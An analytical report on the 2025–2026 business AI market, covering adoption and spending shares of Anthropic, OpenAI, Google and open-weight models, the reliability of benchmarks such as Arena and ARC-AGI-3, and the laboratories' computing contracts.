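Ramp's AI Index tracks the business market through 2025 and 2026. It counts a business as a customer in any month when the business pays for any AI product (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The sample has grown to more than 85,000 American firms, which are more technical than average. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, notes that the index misses large corporations that manage their expenses through other companies, such as American Express. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now republishes the index, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) warns that the index leaves out free tools, AI features built into other software and how much AI each customer uses.

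The table gives the percentage of businesses paying each developer, with releases and other events from around the same time.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Around the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3 | 35.8 | |
| December 2025 | 16.7 | 36.8 | Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| January 2026 | 19.5 | 35.9 | |
| April 2026 | 34.4 | 32.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February) |
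| *Ramp changes its method* | | | |
| May 2026 | 41.0 | 39.5 | GPT-5.5 (spring) |
| June 2026 | 42.4 | 39.5 | |
| July 2026 | 43.5 | 39.7 | Fable 5 returns, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 |
| August 2026 | 43.8 | 39.8 | Price cuts by both companies |
| October 2026 | 44.8 | 40.6 | SpaceXAI reaches 6.3 |

Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic had taken the lead in April 2026. A year earlier, Anthropic had under 8 percent of businesses and OpenAI had about 32 percent, according to VentureBeat. The month in which Anthropic took the lead depends on how payments are tracked. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* used better tracking of payments to both companies and reported that in May Anthropic rose by 2.5 percentage points and OpenAI fell by 0.1. Subtracting those changes puts OpenAI ahead in April, by 39.6 percent to 38.5, so with the new tracking Anthropic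 took the lead in May. With either method, Anthropic gained many customers in half a year.

Most of these customers added Anthropic as a second supplier and kept paying OpenAI, at least at first. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) found that 79 percent of Anthropic's customers in January also paid OpenAI. Both companies lost about 4 percent of their business customers a month, so OpenAI wasn't losing them unusually fast.

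By the spring this had begun to change. According to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52 percent of the businesses that paid either company paid both. If that figure describes April, it allows a rough breakdown:

| Percentage of businesses paying | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | about 15 | about 23 |
| Anthropic only | about 4 | about 12 |
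| OpenAI only | about 20 | about 10 |

Roughly half of Anthropic's gain over those three months came from businesses that paid both, and half from businesses that paid only Anthropic. Some in the second group must have been buying AI for the first time. Ramp also reports that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. That is hard to reconcile with January's finding unless "switched" includes firms that kept paying their old supplier.

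More than half of these customers therefore buy from two developers, while most firms in the Azure study concentrated on one model. Both can be true because a company that spends $10,000 a month on Claude's API and $25 on one ChatGPT subscription counts as a full customer of both developers.

The adoption share also doesn't show OpenAI's recovery in the summer of 2026, because it doesn't change when an existing customer spends more. Anthropic's lead in the table widened from 1.5 percentage points in May to 4.0 in August, even as spending on OpenAI's products recovered. The programmer and blogger Willison quotes a press report that OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen by 35 percent partway through the third quarter, after the launch of GPT-5.6 in July.

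### Scores, price, product design or distribution

Anthropic's rapid climb early in 2026 followed two strong releases. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, describes Claude Opus 4.5 as the turning point and as the first model to carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Traffic from AI agents on OpenRouter tripled in the week after its launch, so a new capability was probably part of the reason for Anthropic's climb.

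OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex at about the same time as Claude Opus 4.6, yet OpenAI's adoption fell by 3.6 points between January and April. Price doesn't explain this, because Ramp judged that Codex did the same tasks more cheaply and that switching cost very little. Distribution doesn't explain it either, since OpenAI began the year with almost twice as many business customers as Anthropic. Product design is a better explanation. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, traces Anthropic's rise to Claude Code and then Claude Cowork.

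Anthropic gained another 3.8 points in April, even though users complained of outages, usage limits and poorer results from Claude in the weeks before the figures came out. Adoption probably lags behind opinion. A company may approve a supplier in February and first pay it in April, and a dissatisfied customer may keep its subscription while moving its work elsewhere.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* called Anthropic's Fable 5 the best model ever to reach the market. In its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending on Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about half as much, made up 25 percent of the tokens they bought from OpenAI, and businesses spent a third more on it than on Fable 5.

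Most Anthropic customers who passed over Fable 5 chose another Claude model, so neither brand nor distribution can explain their choice. The older Claude Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 percent of spending on Anthropic in July, according to Ramp's breakdown, which Willison reproduces. Late that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, half the price of Fable 5. Anthropic said the new model came close to Fable 5 in ability (Fortune, 2026).

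Kharazian concluded that Fable 5 had reached the upper limit of what businesses will pay for performance. That is probably right for everyday work, but the model had other problems besides its price. 凤凰网's *7月美国AI消费* (2026) reports that a government order had forced Anthropic to withdraw it until July 1 and that its price changed several times in July. Anthropic also told users that it would keep their data for 30 days, which Kitson says drew criticism. A bank or hospital might have refused those terms whatever the price.

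OpenAI's recovery is harder to attribute to one cause. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by early September. A separate snapshot of Ramp's index shows OpenAI's average price falling 42 percent to $0.46 and Anthropic's falling 16 percent to $0.61. OpenAI's larger price drop came in the same quarter that its revenue growth caught up with Anthropic's. But OpenAI had also released GPT-5.6, and Kharazian attributes the recovery to its newest products' appeal to developers. Average prices also fell partly because customers chose cheaper models. Some companies made one the default for all staff, and much of the growth in late summer came from models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet.

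Tokens are less interchangeable than salt and wheat, the goods Fortune compared them to. If buyers treated tokens like wheat, Anthropic could not charge a third more on average and still have more customers, although the two averages cover different mixes of models.

SpaceXAI's jump in October, from 4.1 to 6.3 percent of businesses, again seems to be due to product design. Kharazian credits a good coding tool and a popular agent called Grokbot, and thinks the company could follow Anthropic's path. It is too early to agree, because xAI had only 1.5 percent of token volume in Ramp's snapshot, so many of its customers were probably trying it out. Kharazian's *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch* also reported that xAI had doubled its business customers in July 2025 and then gained none in August.

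More experienced buyers seem to want stronger models. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, December 2026) followed firms from the month they first spent $100 on AI. Frontier models accounted for 25.2 percent of their spending after that month and 64 percent by the twenty-first month. Kharazian defines a frontier model as one that costs more than $15 per million tokens written, so the finding shows only that firms move to more expensive models. Firms that were still buying after 21 months may also have had harder work to do from the start.

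Programmers seem to consider a model for serious work only if it scores near the top. Price and the quality of the surrounding tools then decide much of the competition among those models. Small differences in score among the top models seem to have little effect on spending. Distribution matters more where people don't compare models carefully, or where an app gives them one for free. This pattern may not last, because spending keeps shifting. In November, businesses on Ramp spent 6.2 percent less on OpenAI than in October and 5.5 percent more on Anthropic.

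### Why Menlo's shares look different

Menlo Ventures gives Anthropic a much larger lead. It estimates that Anthropic received 55 percent of business spending on model APIs in 2026, up from 40 percent a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27 to 31 percent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent.

The figures differ mainly because Menlo measures each developer's share of spending, while Ramp counts the businesses that pay each one. If every business paid both developers but gave Anthropic $64 of every $100 it spent, both would have an adoption share of 100 percent, and Anthropic would have a spending share of 64 percent.

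Ramp's figures for Fable 5 make it possible to estimate relative spending among its own customers. Fable 5 brought in about 75 percent as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. It made up 11.4 percent of spending on Anthropic's models, and Sol made up 23 percent of spending on OpenAI's. Spending on Anthropic was therefore about

0.75 × 23 / 11.4 ≈ 1.5

times spending on OpenAI. Menlo's shares give a ratio of about 1.8, and the adoption shares for July give 1.1. Most of the disagreement disappears once both sources measure money. The businesses behind this estimate lean further toward technology than Ramp's usual sample, which may favor Anthropic, but they make it unlikely that Menlo invented the lead to flatter its investment.

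Menlo's choice of market still favors Anthropic, because API spending leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions, where OpenAI is strong. Ramp counts those subscriptions but misses large enterprises that Menlo includes. Ramp also observes actual payments, while Demirer and colleagues class Menlo's 2025 report among studies that rely on surveys. Ramp sells software for managing spending on tokens, so it benefits when companies worry about the cost of AI. That might bias its commentary, but it gives Ramp no obvious reason to prefer one developer.

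### Google's scores and Google's sales

Google's small share of API spending seems odd for a company whose models often rank near the top. Gemini 2.5 Pro was state of the art on a range of benchmarks in spring 2025, according to Fradkin. At the end of that year, Google's models were the most used in just over half of the twelve task categories OpenRouter tracks.

Part of the mismatch comes from comparing different years. In 2025, when Google had those rankings, it also had 21 percent of API spending by Menlo's count and at times more than 40 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. The 9 percent figure is from 2026. Menlo's spending figures also run only to September, so a Google model that took first place in October could not have affected them.

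A falling share doesn't have to mean falling sales either. Menlo estimates that total business spending on using AI grew 5.4-fold in a year. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API sales rose by a factor of

5.4 × 9 / 21 ≈ 2.3

even as its share fell by more than half. Much of the new money went to coding. Menlo reports that sales of the laboratories' own coding agents went from $1 billion to $24 billion. Programmers on OpenRouter had preferred first Claude and then Grok. Google could lead in translation, marketing and several other fields and still miss most of the growth.

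Google's low prices also reduce its share of revenue. Fradkin found that its models were much cheaper on average than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. At spring 2025 prices, a customer that moved all its input tokens from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Gemini 2.5 Pro would have cut its input bill by 58 percent, so Google would have gained less revenue than Anthropic lost.

Bundling explains more of Google's low figure at Ramp than of its low figure at Menlo. Ramp found that 6.2 percent of businesses paid for Google's AI in July, but this excludes the many that get Gemini with Google Workspace. Menlo's figure covers the API market, which doesn't include bundled use. Bundling can still shrink that market a little, because an office that already has Gemini in its email has less reason to buy access elsewhere.

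There is also some evidence that better models bring Google customers. Ramp (2025) found that after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, it was adding new customers faster than almost any other company on Ramp's platform, counting only businesses that were not already paying for Workspace or Google Cloud. But Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* measured adoption of Google's AI at only 4.3 percent that December.

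### Why open-weight models have more use than revenue

Menlo finds that open-weight models account for 19 percent of use but only 4 percent of spending. Low prices explain nearly all of that gap. If the two percentages describe the same market, the average price of an open-weight token relative to a closed one is

(4 / 19) / (96 / 81) ≈ 0.18

which makes open-weight tokens about 82 percent cheaper. Demirer and colleagues found a similar discount among models with equal scores.

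It is harder to explain why so few customers take that discount. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss real differences in ability, or that buyers may worry about privacy, support or an unfamiliar brand. Benchmark scores may also overstate some models' ability.

The cost of mistakes probably matters too. Suppose a closed model charges 15 cents to answer a question, an open-weight model charges 2 cents, and a wrong answer wastes $100 of an employee's time. The 13-cent saving disappears if the open model fails just 0.13 percentage points more often. For a long coding task that costs $30 with the closed model and $4 with the open one, the open model can fail up to 26 points more often before the saving disappears. Open-weight models should therefore appeal most to heavy users, and this is what Ramp sees. Its *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that only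 5.8 percent of businesses that spent on AI in June 2026 paid for model-serving platforms, which offer many open-weight and Chinese models. The median spending of those businesses was $248 per employee, about 23 times that of the median AI buyer.

These firms were adding open-weight models to those they already bought. Of the businesses on such platforms, 93.2 percent also paid Anthropic and 85.8 percent also paid OpenAI. The platforms sell closed models too, so the number of firms using open-weight models through them is probably lower still. But a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers won't appear in these payment records as a customer of any developer.

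Kharazian estimated that open-weight models accounted for 1 percent of business spending on Ramp by December, not counting companies that run the models themselves. Kharazian compares open-weight models to low-cost airlines, which carry a minority of passengers but limit what the big carriers can charge. Competition from these models may explain part of the fall in OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices, even though most of the two companies' customers have never used them.

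## Do benchmark scores stay accurate when sales depend on them?

Programmers rarely consider a model for serious work unless it scores near the top, so developers advertise their scores. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, lists three scores of 98 percent or more in its opening lines. Scores like these still separate strong models from weak ones, but they are a poor guide to which of the top few is best, because a developer can gain points by choosing what to submit and how to run the test.

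### How the main measures work, and who pays for them

Artificial Analysis runs every model through the same tests and averages the results into one index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, which combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. A program can grade some of the tests, for example by checking whether repaired code runs correctly. Others, such as a simulated business project lasting several weeks, require judgment, so models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade them. The firm uses all three to reduce bias toward work by models from a grader's own family. Part of the firm's income comes from subscriptions, which customers need to read its full quarterly report.

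An average like this only works if every model takes every test. The research group Epoch AI uses a method that doesn't require this, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. If models A and B both took one test, and B and C both took another, the method can place A and C on the same scale even if they took no test in common. It needs many models to have taken more than one of the tests, and any flaws in the tests carry over into its estimates. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that relies largely on grants, though OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, its best-known mathematics test.

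Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the names. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that also produces ratings in sports and online games. On a scale of the kind Arena uses, the chance that a voter prefers A to B is

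1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the votes, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52 percent.

Arena began as a research project at Berkeley and is now a business that depends on the companies it ranks. It sells AI developers and other firms detailed analyses of how its users judge their models. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put its annualized revenue at $100 million in June. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers. Blind voting makes it hard to buy a higher rank directly, but paying customers learn more about what Arena's voters like.

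The ARC Prize Foundation, another nonprofit, writes tests that are easy for people but have been hard for models. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that humans can solve every game and that the score also depends on how few actions the player needs.

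### Llama 4 and the best of 27

In April 2025, Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, debuted in second place on Arena. This puzzled people who tried it and thought it was worse than models ranked below it. A press report from the time, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, gives the likely reason, which is that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it gave users. When Arena tested the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd.

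Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 anonymous variants on Arena in the month before the launch, or 43 including those on Arena's separate ranking for image tasks. Google had tested 10 between January and March. Arena showed developers the scores privately and did not require them to publish any. The counts are estimates. TechCrunch points out that the researchers identified the variants by asking each one which company had made it, and models sometimes get this wrong. Several of the researchers also worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized. But Arena confirmed that it had helped Meta with testing before the release.

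Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Every score contains some luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes. Suppose 27 equally good variants have independent errors that follow a normal distribution. The chance that all 27 errors stay below x standard deviations is

Φ(x)^27

where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error does. One variant has an 84 percent chance of staying below one standard deviation, but the chance that all 27 do is only 1 percent. For two standard deviations the chance is 54 percent, and for three it is 96 percent. So the top score is almost always between one and three standard deviations too high, and on average it is 2.0 too high. A developer that tested a single variant would be right on average.

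Singh and colleagues also tested Arena by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models scored between them. If the margin is the usual 95 percent confidence interval, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points above its true level.

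LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objected that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer that publishes only its highest score is selecting for noise that raises its score.

LMArena had a better objection to the paper's estimate of the effect's size. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing and reported about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena noted that the result depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

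The number of votes explains much of the difference between 11 points and 20. When models are evenly matched, the standard deviation of a score after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. The best of 50 equally good variants scores on average 2.25 standard deviations too high, or about 14 points after 3,000 votes, which is close to LMArena's figure.

The inflation also fades once the public votes on the released model. If luck added 22 points to the winning variant's score in its first 1,000 votes, the combined score after 3,000 new votes would be only about 5 or 6 points too high. LMArena is therefore right that the bias disappears in the long run, but developers cite their Arena rankings when they launch a model, which is when the bias is largest.

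Model variants do differ, and choosing the best one can improve the product. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059. If the true differences between variants are about as large as the measurement error, roughly half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. LMArena argues that private testing helps developers find their best model. This is reasonable if Arena voters want the same things as the model's eventual users.

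### What Arena changed and what later audits found

Arena still lets developers test several anonymous variants and withdraw them. It didn't adopt the paper's main proposals to publish every score and cap the number of variants. But under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It had first promised to do this only when more than ten variants were tested in parallel.

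Developers that preview a model publicly on Arena must also confirm in writing that it is the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can retest it. Under that rule, Meta's Llama 4 entry should have come down. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 models while officially listing only 47 as retired.

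Small leads would be unreliable even without private testing. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), Yang and Chen audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored downloadable models on fixed sets of questions. In 391 of the 394 pairs they compared of adjacently ranked models from different developers, the higher model's lead was too small to rule out chance, even before accounting for hidden variants.

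They also calculated the effect of hidden variants that resemble each other. Versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, so 27 of them can increase the lead needed to be convincing only as much as 5 to 19 independent versions would. The reduction is probably smaller on Arena, where each variant gets different voters and requests.

First place on Arena can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing 0.003 percent of the votes could change the top of the ranking. The paper also cites researchers who showed that adding a few hundred fake votes to 1.7 million could have the same effect. Some of this fragility is unavoidable when the leading models are nearly equal. A buyer could sensibly treat the top five as tied, but a developer gains more from advertising sole first place than a five-way tie.

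### Answers that please voters

Arena's voters can easily see whether an answer is friendly, detailed and well laid out, but they rarely have time to check its facts. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy found Claude 3.5 to be one of the strongest models for everyday use at a time when it ranked much lower on Arena, while some small models with little knowledge of the world ranked near the top. This is only one person's experience, but it fits what happened with Llama 4. Since 2024, Arena has also published scores that correct for length and formatting, but the correction can't remove the effect of charm or flattery.

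*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found that Arena's users raised their standards over time, even for model versions that hadn't changed. This doesn't distort a comparison between two models in the same vote, but it makes falling satisfaction an unreliable sign that a model has become worse.

### Leaked questions and familiar ones

Models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and published test questions can end up in it. Suppose a model can solve half of the questions on a test, but has memorized the answers to a random tenth of them. It gets that tenth right and half of the rest, so it scores

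0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 percent

instead of 50. Five points can be enough to decide first place, and the model's customers get nothing for them. A developer may not even know that this has happened.

Training on similar questions can have a larger effect. Singh and colleagues compared versions of a model trained on different mixtures of data. On ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style requests, the version trained with no Arena conversations had a win rate of 23.5 percent, while the version trained with 70 percent Arena conversations had a win rate of 49.9 percent. The added Arena data had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena fairly replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much among human voters. Still, a developer could evidently double a model's score on one kind of test without making the model better in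 general.

The big developers have the most Arena data to train on. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI's models received 20.4 percent of the data and Google's 19.2 percent. LMArena disputed the paper's figure of about 9 percent for open models, saying the true share was 40.9 percent. The two sides mostly disagreed about the definition of "open". The paper's 9 percent covers only fully open-source models, and adding its 29.7 percent for open-weight models gives almost 39 percent.

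Testers can keep their questions secret. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the share of its index that comes from private test sets to 40 percent, saying it wanted to prevent gaming. It also dropped a well-known science test on which the best models had no room left to improve. But anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to its developer's servers. The developer could in principle collect them, although it would still have to work out the answers.

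### Setups that suit one model

A model's score also depends on the software around it, which controls what the model remembers, which tools it can use and how long it may work. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays each game over many separate requests, and the standard setup lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that this limit made GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was. OpenAI's setup preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's setup.

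ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with and without OpenAI's features. Its best scores were 99.9 percent with them and 62.7 percent on the standard setup. The run with the features cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 without them, because the model could reuse its earlier work. The setup affected the score more than reasoning effort did. At low effort, Astra scored 98.0 percent with the features and 17.5 percent on the standard setup.

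The setup can also change which model leads. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November with the adapted setup and 70.3 percent with the standard one. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports a score of 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup. Anthropic's model therefore leads when both use the standard setup, but anyone who saw only the 100 percent score would assume that OpenAI's does.

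The standard setup gives a fairer comparison between developers, and the adapted setup is closer to what a customer gets after switching on OpenAI's features. But a score from one setup can't show that a model is better than a rival tested on the other. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, while OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra opened with only the 99.9 percent score.

A similar problem affects people who use models through a chat application. Most testers send their questions through the API, but the application adds its own instructions, tools and limits. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that API scores don't reliably carry over to chat applications.

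### Which model makes up the fewest answers?

For factual reliability, the choice of measure can reverse the ranking. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 factual questions, which a model may decline to answer. The firm reports accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right, and a "hallucination rate", which is really a rate of bad guessing. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

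The leading models differ widely in how often they guess. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 percent. Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4 percent, but Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 79 percent.

Two invented models show why both figures matter. Each answers 1,000 questions:

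| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 600 |
| Wrong | 20 | 236 |
| Declined | 480 | 164 |
| Guessing rate | 4% | 59% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 4% | 28% |

The model that guesses more often also answers more questions correctly, but more than a quarter of its answers are wrong. A programmer who can test each answer might prefer it, but a nurse looking up a dose should not. The guessing rate is a poor measure by itself, because a model that declined every question would score perfectly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model judging by its name, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard.

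Accuracy makes up 10 percent of the firm's overall index and the guessing rate 5 percent. With these weights, the cautious model gains 1.75 points on the bold one. If the full 15 percent went to accuracy, the bold model would gain 1.5 points on the cautious one. No choice of weights is neutral, because the right weights depend on how much a mistake harms the buyer.

Developers' own figures can differ greatly from independent measurements. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that, on launch day, the company had changed the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2 to 2 percent and the previous model's from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51 percent for Astra. The two figures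 probably measure different things. An error rate is much lower if it counts all answers, including those to easy questions, than if it counts only questions the model failed to answer correctly. But a customer who saw only one of the figures would get a misleading impression of how Astra behaves when it doesn't know something.

The overall index is sensitive to such choices too. It put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on September 4 and had them tied at 53 points on September 9, while Artificial Analysis was revising its tests. Astra was better at tasks in a command-line terminal, by 59 to 52 percent, while Fable was better at long business projects. Astra also cost $3.26 per task compared with Fable's $7.63, so a buyer with a tight budget would have reason to prefer it. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now lists the model at 57 points on a later version of the index, but scores from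 different versions can't show whether a model has improved.

### Do higher scores mean more useful models?

Even so, different tests largely agree. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed the scores that Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations with results on all twelve tests, the average correlation between two tests was 0.79. A developer could train its model to do well on one test, but it would struggle to fake good results on a dozen. Much of the agreement reflects progress over time, since release date accounted for about half of the variation in general ability among models.

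This agreement is less helpful for choosing between the leaders. The correlation covers a wide range of models, and nearly any test can separate strong models from weak ones. The top few differ much less, so their strengths on particular tasks and the errors in the tests matter more. Testers often don't report those errors. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks, only 16 percent of which came with estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests. Competition makes the problem worse as models catch up with each other. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found the gap between the top models shrinking and competition moving toward cost, reliability and practical usefulness.

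Benchmarks also cover a narrow range of work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 39.7 percent of benchmarking effort goes into subjects like mathematics and coding, while the related occupations make up 3.5 percent of American jobs. Engineering teams do most of the spending on Ramp, so this mismatch matters less to the developers' current customers than to an insurer or a school that wants to know whether the best coding model is also the best one for its staff.

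Wan and colleagues built cheaper tests from the tasks of particular occupations and tried them on ten models. The results predicted scores on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, better than general benchmarks did. So a test that resembles the job seems more informative than a general one. But GDPval is itself a test, so predicting its scores doesn't establish that these tests can predict whether an employee gets more done.

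Their results also show how hard it is to judge office work automatically. An AI judge graded the answers, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, won 35 of the 37 work activities that had a clear winner, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may have given the best answers, but it may also have written in a way that appealed to the judge, much as Llama 4 appealed to Arena's voters.

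Experiments with people come closer to measuring usefulness. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gave consultants, data analysts and managers models of different ability and measured the speed and quality of their work. Participants worked faster with more capable models, so benchmark progress brings practical gains. The paper criticizes most other tests, including GDPval, for grading what a model produces alone when people usually work with it. But such experiments are slow and expensive, and a laboratory may release a new model before the results for the old one come out. They are better suited to comparing the usefulness of successive generations of models than that of two rivals released in the same month.

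### What buyers can check for themselves

A buyer can avoid many of these problems by running two models on its own work. The questions are private, the setup is the one that its employees will use, and the buyer decides which mistakes matter. The main difficulty is sample size. Suppose one model completes 80 of 100 tasks and the other completes 70. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 6 percentage points

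so a lead of 10 points could still be luck. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 3 points and the same lead would be convincing. Giving both models the same tasks usually helps further, because neither can then benefit from an easier set.

At the per-task costs that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, a 400-task trial would cost about $4,400, plus the time spent grading the results. That is trivial for the heaviest spenders on Ramp. But a 50-employee firm with median spending would use more than five months of its AI budget, so it is much more likely to rely on the published rankings.

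## What do the computing deals reveal about the laboratories?

Even buyers who know which model is best can use it only if its developer has enough chips to run it. Compute is so scarce that Anthropic now rents it from a direct competitor.

### Why compute limits both training and sales

A laboratory uses similar chips to train its models and to serve its customers. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about

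6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, while each token that the finished model reads or writes takes about 2 × N. A training run therefore uses as much computing as serving 3 × D tokens. For a run on 20 trillion tokens (an invented figure), that is 60 trillion tokens, worth $1.5 billion at $25 per million. The sales actually lost would be smaller, because chips work less efficiently when they answer customers and because most tokens that customers pay for are the cheaper ones the model reads. Still, a laboratory that is short of chips has to choose between selling its current model and building the next one.

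Anthropic has put most of its compute budget into its next model, so when it runs short of capacity for customers, that is partly by choice.

A laboratory with too few chips can lower usage limits, raise prices, slow its service or turn customers away. A better product may then end up with fewer customers than a worse one. Suppose 150 customers prefer model A and 80 prefer model B, but A's developer can serve only 100 customers and B's can serve 120. Of the 50 customers who can't get A, 40 settle for B and 10 go without. B then has 120 customers and A has 100, although nearly twice as many people preferred A.

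Anthropic probably lost some business for lack of computing capacity in the spring of 2026, when its users complained of outages and usage limits. The market research firm IDC (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic had less committed capacity than OpenAI and needed more to keep product quality and adoption in step with demand. The small technology site devtake links the chips that Anthropic then rented from SpaceX to a doubling of Claude Code's usage limits. But Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers that spring, so the shortage can't have been severe enough to decide the ranking.

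Google has also run short, although it designs its own chips. It agreed in June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month until mid-2029 for access to Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), and said that this would help it meet demand. (The headline figure is in Singapore dollars.)

### Anthropic's contract with SpaceX

SpaceX's Colossus data centers in Memphis were meant for training and running Grok. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of the first one, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its share-offering documents (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026, and either company could leave on 90 days' notice. The payments would total nearly $45 billion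 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told regulators about their contract. By June the contract covered about 325,000 chips across both Colossus data centers, which works out to about $3,850 per chip per month, or $5.30 an hour. The terms had also changed so that neither side could give notice in the first three months.

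The short notice period was SpaceX's idea. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes Musk's reason: "Because We Might Need The Compute Back". The short notice also helped SpaceX when the SEC asked why the company hadn't filed the agreements publicly. SpaceX answered that its business didn't depend on them, since either side could end the agreements and other customers would readily take the capacity.

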